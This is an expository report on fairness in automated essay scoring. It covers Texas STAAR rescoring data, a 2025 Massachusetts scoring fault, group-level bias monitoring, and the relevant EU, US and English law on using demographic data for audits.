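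Having humans review borderline essays can correct a small, uniform shift in scores. Suppose an engine calculates a decimal score, rounds it to a whole number, and sends the essay to a human if the decimal is within 0.1 of a rounding cutoff such as 3.5. If the engine scores a group 0.05 too low, essays that should have scored between 3.50 and 3.55 drop from a 4 to a 3. Their decimals now fall between 3.45 and 3.50, so humans review all of them. If the shift is 0.3, essays that should have scored between 3.5 and 3.8 drop to a 3, but humans review only those now between 3.4 and 3.5. Those now between 3.2 and 3.4, two thirds of the affected range, keep the lower score without review.

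Larger errors on a minority of essays are harder to catch. An engine may misinterpret an unfamiliar way of organizing an argument and give the essay a 3.0, far from any border. Its confidence in that score may be unreliable because it is based on human scores for the training essays, few of which come from a small group. If raters marked down the same feature in the training essays, the engine will correctly predict that human raters would agree with its score, and no measure of confidence will reveal the penalty.

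A random sample of essays can reveal consistent underscoring because it includes essays the engine scored confidently. Texas also sends a random sample to human scorers, but an agency has to separate the results by group to see a fault that affects only one group.

Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically rescored a student's essay when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level, regardless of the engine's confidence (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The law that replaces STAAR from 2027–28 requires this rescoring by hand, and the agency announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* that it would start early. The replacement tests would keep the mix of machine and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

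Under this rule, human readers rescore essays where a single point matters most, and students don't have to request or pay for it. It can still miss larger errors. In English I, two scorers mark each essay and their scores are added, for a maximum of 10 points, according to the agency's 2026 scoring guide. If both scores are one point too low, a student whose correct total is exactly at the cut ends up two points below it and gets no automatic rescore.

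### Texas

The widely repeated count of 21 US states using machine scoring dates from 2019, before Texas adopted its current engine.

The consequences of a Texas score vary by grade. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a low score does not affect the grades or academic progress of students in grades 3 to 8. In high school, passing English II is part of the graduation requirements for the classes of 2026 and 2027, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025). House Bill 8 ends that requirement starting in 2027–28.

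Scores at every grade count toward the A to F ratings that the state gives schools and districts. Five consecutive years of failing ratings at one campus can lead to a state takeover of the district. A scoring difference that affects one group has a larger effect on schools where that group makes up more of the students. If underscoring lowers group B's pass rate by 4 percentage points, a school's overall pass rate falls by 3.2 points if group B makes up 80 per cent of its students, and by 0.8 points if the group makes up 20 per cent.

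Public criticism began when zeros rose on the first essays the engine scored. State officials pointed out that many of those students were retaking the test, and that a 2023 redesign had made zeros possible for answers without coherent structure or evidence. Because these changes happened close together, no one can tell from the rise in zeros how much the engine contributed or how it affected particular groups.

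Rescoring gives more direct evidence about individual essays. Menchaca reports that schools requested 2,758 rescores of reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. About 28 per cent of the 2025 requests had produced a change by late July that year, and about 21 per cent of the 2026 requests raised a score. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of all open-ended reading responses. Most of the rest were never contested, so their scores may not all be correct.

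Ordinary disagreement between raters could produce many of these increases. Texas does not lower a score after a requested rescore, so chance can only help the student. Two Texas raters disagree on 26 to 40 per cent of scores for ideas or conventions. Suppose each disagreement is one point, upward and downward disagreements are equally common, and disagreements on the two scores are unrelated. If a fraction $u$ of second scores is higher on each part, the chance that the essay's total rises is

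$$2u(1-2u)+u^2 = 2u-3u^2.$$

With $u$ between 0.13 and 0.20, the total would rise for 21 to 28 per cent of essays even if the first scorer had no consistent tendency to score low. This range matches the statewide figures, though partly by chance, since districts choose which answers to contest and some requests concern short answers. Still, a rate of this size does not prove a fault in the engine.

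The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 85 per cent of roughly 450 rescored third-grade tests from Dallas rose in score, nearly 40 per cent of them by at least 4 points out of 10. Across the state, about 70 per cent of contested third-grade tests rose in score. Dallas may have picked unusually doubtful scores, but increases this frequent and large suggest a problem with the original scoring, whether in the machine, the human raters or the way the scorers applied the rubric.

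A group of districts challenged the state's testing and ratings in court, partly because of machine scoring, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a human agreed but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is correct when one extra rater rescores one essay, but several independent raters reading a random sample of essays could show whether the engine's scores were too low on average.

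### Who could afford a rescore

State officials told the San Antonio Report that Texas's $50 fee for an unsuccessful rescore predates machine scoring. The fee is small for one essay, but a district that contests thousands risks a large bill. The next table estimates the fees for Dallas and Alpine from the number of unchanged scores. The Arlington payment comes from CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

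| District | Tests or answers rescored | Share raised | Cost to the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | about 43% | about $131,000 |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | about $176,000 |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,300 | about a fifth, if the fee was $50 | more than $170,000 |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | about 37% | about $2,500 |

The spending benefited both schools and students. Six Arlington schools rose by a letter grade, including one that went from F to D, and 38 others gained points. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 contested tests came back with higher scores, and seven students moved from failing to passing English. Some could skip a remedial class, one could stay in a basketball period, and another could fit in an advanced course.

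Most students at Thomas Jefferson come from low-income families, and the principal, Ben Jones, thought it unlikely that their parents would risk $50 on a second reading. The students got one because their district paid for it. A student who wrote the same essay in a district that did not contest the score might have kept the lower one. Access to rescoring was therefore unequal, but the published figures do not show whether students of different incomes or ethnicities had their essays rescored equally often.

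Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a different kind of correction in September 2026, in which experts reviewed brief typed answers, such as a single word or number, and gave about 27,200 students extra credit. An official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had scored none of these answers, so the episode is evidence of overly strict scoring rules, not of machine error on essays. It also shows the advantage of correcting a type of error everywhere, because the state reviewed more than 1.6 million tests and students received credit whether or not anyone had complained.

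### The 2025 error in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, a technical fault produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 2025, or roughly 0.2 per cent. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports the state education department's figures and says the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average almost ten per district.

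A teacher in Lowell noticed the scoring problem in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a local administrator reread three essays. Two of the scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays, checked further random batches and resolved the issue in early August.

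This was a proven machine-scoring failure, but the public figures do not show that it affected any demographic group more than others. It was discovered because at least one error was extreme, and a teacher who knows a student's work can see that a zero is wrong. Underscoring by 0.10 standard deviations would be harder to notice, because it might take one point off only two or three essays in a group of 25, and two careful raters often differ by that much.

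### Appeals and monitoring without group labels

The Texas and Massachusetts cases show that scoring errors and disagreements can change real decisions, but not that an essay engine harmed one demographic group more than another. EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) raised fairness as an open question for English learners, who make up about 20 per cent of Texas public school students. Human raters score all Spanish-language STAAR answers, so the concern is about English learners who write in English.

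In 2024, every essay question in Texas met the state's criteria for every group, which is somewhat reassuring. But an engine can score a group 0.10 too low and still meet a limit of 0.15. If it scored the group 0.15 too low, the pass rate in the opening example would fall to 44 per cent, a loss of almost 6,000 passes per 100,000 students. The loss on STAAR would be smaller because the essay is only part of the total score.

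Appeals cannot replace this kind of monitoring. In the opening example, 4,000 group B students fail because the engine scores their essays too low. If a tenth of them appeal and every appeal succeeds, 400 pass and 3,600 still fail. Each successful appeal looks like an ordinary disagreement about one essay, and the engine keeps scoring later students the same way.

Appeal records without group labels also hide differences between groups. Suppose rescoring raises 28 per cent of contested essays from group B and 20 per cent from everyone else, and group B submits a tenth of the appeals. The overall rate is 20.8 per cent, which doesn't reveal the difference. If the fee makes group B's families appeal less often, their results affect the overall rate even less. Texas's published breakdown for 2026 shows whether a machine or a human gave the original score, but not which groups the students belonged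 to.

Routine monitoring has the same weakness if it covers only overall results. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that it regularly compares machine and human scores during the testing period. If the engine does not match human scoring well enough, the agency pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all affected responses. That would help every underscored student, including those who never appealed. But if group B writes a tenth of the essays, underscoring it by 0.10 lowers the overall average by only 0.01, far too little to trigger a pause.

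A district usually has its students' records, so it could match a set of rescoring results, like Dallas's 5,420 in one year, to English-learner status or ethnicity and compare how often scores rose. This comparison would be rough because staff may choose essays differently for different students, and requested rescores never record a lower score. A better audit would draw a random sample of essays from each group, have human raters score them without seeing the machine's scores, and count how often the human scores were higher or lower. The agency could still promise not to lower any student's result.

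## Laws and professional standards on fairness evidence and demographic data

A testing organization that audits essay scores by demographic group needs to know what evidence of fair scoring the law requires and whether the law allows it to collect or estimate the group labels needed to produce that evidence. Laws can conflict on these points, since one may require the organization to look for bias while another restricts its use of students' ethnicity.

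### Essay scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of these systems, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes those intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives as an example a system that evaluates tests or exams counting towards a final evaluation, even if it only proposes grades. A language app that learners choose for themselves is not high-risk if it leads to no credential.

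A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. One exemption covers tools that detect unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. The European Commission applies it to software that flags changes in a teacher's grading for a human assessor to investigate.

A check score is harder to classify. It does not count towards the result, and a human makes every scoring decision, so it resembles the exempt software. But it determines which essays get a second reading. In the earlier borderline example, this alone cut the writer's chance of passing from 84 to 68 per cent. A regulator could reasonably decide that this influence is material. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission's detailed guidance was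 due by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out only in May.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the Act's rules on data, sets out the main duty on bias for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Other parts of the Act require the technical documentation and, where appropriate, the instructions for users to cover accuracy for specific groups.

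None of these provisions sets a numerical limit such as an SMD of 0.10. Technical standards may eventually add detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognized one is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. For now, a provider has to justify its own choice of groups, measures and limits.

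### Using sensitive data to detect bias in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including ethnic origin and health. An organization needs a specific legal ground to use these data, in addition to the ordinary grounds required for all personal data. Sex is not one of the specially protected kinds, so comparing girls and boys is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. A disability label will usually count as health data. The status of first language is less clear, because it can reveal ethnic origin.

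Estimating ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid these restrictions. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data revealing sensitive information indirectly can receive the same protection as data that states it directly. A file giving each student a 0.9 or 0.2 probability of belonging to an ethnic group would therefore probably need the same safeguards as a file of self-reported labels.

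The European Union's AI Act provides a legal ground for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this provision from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The provision originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organizations that use those systems, such as schools, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

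The use must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict controls and duties of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
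- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, tests that need no demographic data matter legally. If a provider suspects that its engine penalizes a dialect, a paired test on invented essays may be enough to find the fault, and the provider would then have little reason to collect data on ethnicity. A paired test cannot show how much a group loses overall, so a provider that needs to know this has a stronger case for collecting demographic labels.

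Because Article 4a bars access by other parties, a school that relies on it cannot send its students' ethnicity to the scoring company. The company can instead send the scores to the school, which then makes the comparison. The deletion requirement also complicates audits of a test that runs every year. An agency that refits its engine annually needs to check it each time, and may have to justify keeping the demographic labels or collecting them again.

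Article 4a does not create data that nobody holds. French schools, for example, do not record students' ethnicity. An auditor there could more easily start with home language or country of birth, but these would not reveal differences between ethnic groups whose members were all born in France and speak French at home. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the rule that organizations collect no more personal data than they need. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal had yet to complete the EU's legislative process.

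### Permission before the duty

The Digital Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. As a result, the permission to use sensitive data took effect more than 16 months before the duty to look for bias.

| Date | Rule for essay scoring |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 4a takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk duties, now postponed |
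| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for new systems that evaluate learning outcomes |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union says it gave the permission early so that providers can prepare. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require an exam board in the EU to check its scoring engine for group differences, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

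If a private company has an engine on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the engine's design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether refitting an engine to new essays every year, as Texas does, would count as a significant change. If it does not, an engine sold only to private customers could stay outside these duties for years.

### Reporting and peer review in the United States

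US federal law requires states to collect much of the information needed to check fairness. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, states must test reading in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and publish the results by ethnicity, sex, disability, economic disadvantage and English-learner status, among other categories. States can withhold results for groups so small that the figures would be unreliable or identify a student.

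These reports show the gaps between groups in final scores, but not whether a scoring engine widened them. In the earlier pass-rate example, the state would publish group B's pass rate of 46 per cent, and readers could not tell that it would have been 50 per cent with human scoring. To show that, the state would also have to publish each group's average machine and human scores for the same essays, which federal law does not specifically require.

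Peer review comes closer to addressing bias. Outside experts assess the technical evidence for each state's tests on behalf of the US Department of Education. In its 2018 guide, the department asks states to show that their scoring is reliable and that their tests are fair across student groups. A state could include evidence of how machine and human scores differ for each group. Texas already had such results for its 2024 essay questions. Peer review does not cover the GRE, the GMAT or commercial programs that teachers use in class.

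### The testing Standards

Federal law also requires state tests to be consistent with recognized professional standards. The main set is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, written by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition appears to be current. It predates large neural scorers and ChatGPT, but its rules do not depend on the type of scoring engine.

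Under Standard 4.19, developers who score complex answers by algorithm should document the typical answers at each score level and the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. Under Standard 6.8, they should also document the algorithm's accuracy. Neither standard mentions demographic groups, so a developer could satisfy both with overall agreement figures.

The requirement for group evidence comes from the chapter on fairness. Under Standard 3.8, developers or users of any test that scores written or other constructed answers should collect and report evidence that the scores are valid for relevant subgroups. Standard 3.6 requires them to investigate when credible evidence suggests that scores may mean different things for different groups. An organization without group labels is unlikely to find such evidence, so Standard 3.6 alone would give it a reason not to collect them. Standard 3.8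 removes that reason because it applies before anyone has found a problem.

The Standards do not set a limit on the difference between machine and human scores. They are not law, but they matter legally when a statute or contract refers to them, or when a court uses them to judge whether a testing organization acted reasonably.

### Student privacy in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally stops schools from disclosing identifiable student records without consent. It has exceptions for contractors who do work that a school would otherwise do itself, and for audits and evaluations of education programmes. With a suitable agreement and controls, a state or district can therefore give a scoring company students' ethnicity for a fairness check. Many states have stricter laws.

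FERPA does not specifically prohibit a contractor from estimating students' ethnicity, but the contractor may use the records it receives only for the purpose the school disclosed them for. If a school sends names so that the contractor can return scores to the right students, the contractor would need the school's agreement to use those names to estimate ethnicity from surnames.

FERPA covers schools and agencies that receive federal education funding, and limits what their contractors can do with student records. It generally does not cover records that a private admission-testing company collects directly from its customers. Such a company can ask for their ethnicity, subject to other privacy laws, though many test takers may decline to answer.

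### Disparate impact under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, federal agencies also had regulations against disparate impact, where a policy puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. An engine that scored Black students too low could have fallen under these rules even if its developers had never considered race.

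The Title VI disparate-impact regulations now have much less practical force. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations. The repeal did not directly change the Education Department's separate regulation, but the president's order also calls for repealing or amending such rules across the government. A federal case against a state based only on unequal essay scores is now unlikely.

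Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but it is much harder to prove. Evidence that officials knew an engine scored a group's essays too low would help a plaintiff, who would normally also have to show that they chose or kept the engine at least partly because of that effect. Some state laws go further. Illinois, for example, lets people sue state and local government over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, national origin or sex.

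States must still publish test results by group after the federal change, because a different law requires it. However, the federal government has become much less likely to ask what caused any unequal results.

### Linking scores to labels without sharing identities

A state usually holds its students' group labels, while a scoring company may receive only essays. They can still measure group differences together:

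1. The state gives each essay a random code and keeps the list that connects codes to students.
2. It removes names and other obvious clues from the essays, then sends the text and codes to the company.
3. The company returns a machine score for each code. Human raters score a sample of the same essays without seeing the machine scores.
4. The state uses the codes to join both scores to its group labels.
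5. The state calculates the number of essays, the average machine and human scores and the standard deviation for each group. It sends the company only these results.

The code should be random rather than a scrambled version of the student number. Nine-digit student numbers have only a billion possible values, so a computer can run them all through a known scrambling formula to find the match. FERPA's rule on coded records for education research also forbids codes based on personal information.

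Group results can still reveal an individual's score error. Suppose a state reports that machine scoring gave 50 English learners a total of 6 points too few. One student then withdraws, and the state reports a total of 5 points too few for the other 49. Anyone who knows who left can work out that the machine scored that student one point too low. The state can reduce this risk by withholding results for very small groups and not publishing overlapping versions of the same figures.

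The essays can also identify people, because a student may name a sibling, a teacher or a town, and automatic removal will miss some of these details. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that written exam answers are personal data. In 2025 it added that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify people from it. A scoring company could use that ruling to argue that its coded essays fall outside the GDPR, but the argument would be weak for essays full of personal details.

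Averages show that a group has a problem but not why. To help find the cause, the company can send the state each essay's score and measured features, such as length and spelling errors, so the state can compare the features across groups. Or the company can supply analysis software for the state to run on its own computers. Both options keep students' demographic labels with the state, but the state needs staff who can do the analysis and will report unwelcome results.

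### Ofqual and AI marking in England

Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, has been more cautious than the US states that use machine scoring. Booth reports in *Ofqual* that Jo Saxton, a former chief regulator, said Ofqual would not allow exam boards to rely solely on AI to mark students' work. Saxton did see a role for AI in checking human marking, which resembles the GRE's use of a check score.

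Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Saxton's successor, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A-levels, the main exams taken at 16 and 18. A UK Parliament transcript records that Ofqual was about to publish research on AI in marking. Ofqual (2024) set out its approach to regulating AI in April 2024 and updated it on 16 July 2026, so exam boards should not rely on the earlier text.

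Ofqual's general rules require exam boards in England to monitor qualifications for features that could disadvantage students who share a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. Exam boards must remove any disadvantage they cannot justify. The Equality Act 2010 also prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. Both sets of rules apply whether people or machines do the marking.

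UK data protection law makes that monitoring easier by specifically allowing the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, subject to safeguards. The government's National Pupil Database holds the ethnicity and first language of pupils in state schools. An English exam board testing a scoring engine could therefore ask for an analysis that links scores to these records, instead of guessing pupils' backgrounds from their surnames.

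### Arguments over collecting group data

Supporters of collecting group data argue that it is often the only way to find out whether an engine treats a group fairly, because overall agreement with human scores and weak proxies for group membership can both miss a disadvantage. An organization that never collects this data can truthfully say it has found no bias, even if its engine has a large one.

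A leaked ethnicity or disability record can harm a student long after the test, and a government could demand the data for another purpose, such as identifying students from immigrant families. These risks are serious, but they weigh more against giving scoring companies copies of the data than against using records that schools already hold. If no records exist, collecting the data for an audit creates these risks, so the case for collecting it needs to be stronger.

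According to the National Law Review, the European data protection authorities said in a joint opinion of January 2026 that sensitive data should be used to detect bias only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The final Digital Omnibus kept the strict necessity test.

Sample size can help an agency decide what is necessary. With about 154 essays per group, the figure given earlier, five groups would need about 770 labelled essays, far fewer than the number of students who take a state test. Ten essays from a small group would give a margin of error of about 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for 154 essays. Collecting those ten labels would expose the students to some risk without showing whether the engine is fair to them, unless the agency can combine results from several years or questions.

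Organizations also worry that measuring a disparity creates evidence against them. In the United States, they may fear that correcting it will lead to accusations of intentional discrimination. That fear has some basis if the correction adds points to one group's scores. US employment law explicitly bans adjusting test scores by race, and doing so in education would also invite a legal challenge. But an organization can use group labels to find a fault and then correct it for everyone. If an engine gives too much credit for length, its developer can reduce the weight given to length for all students without giving the engine any demographic data.
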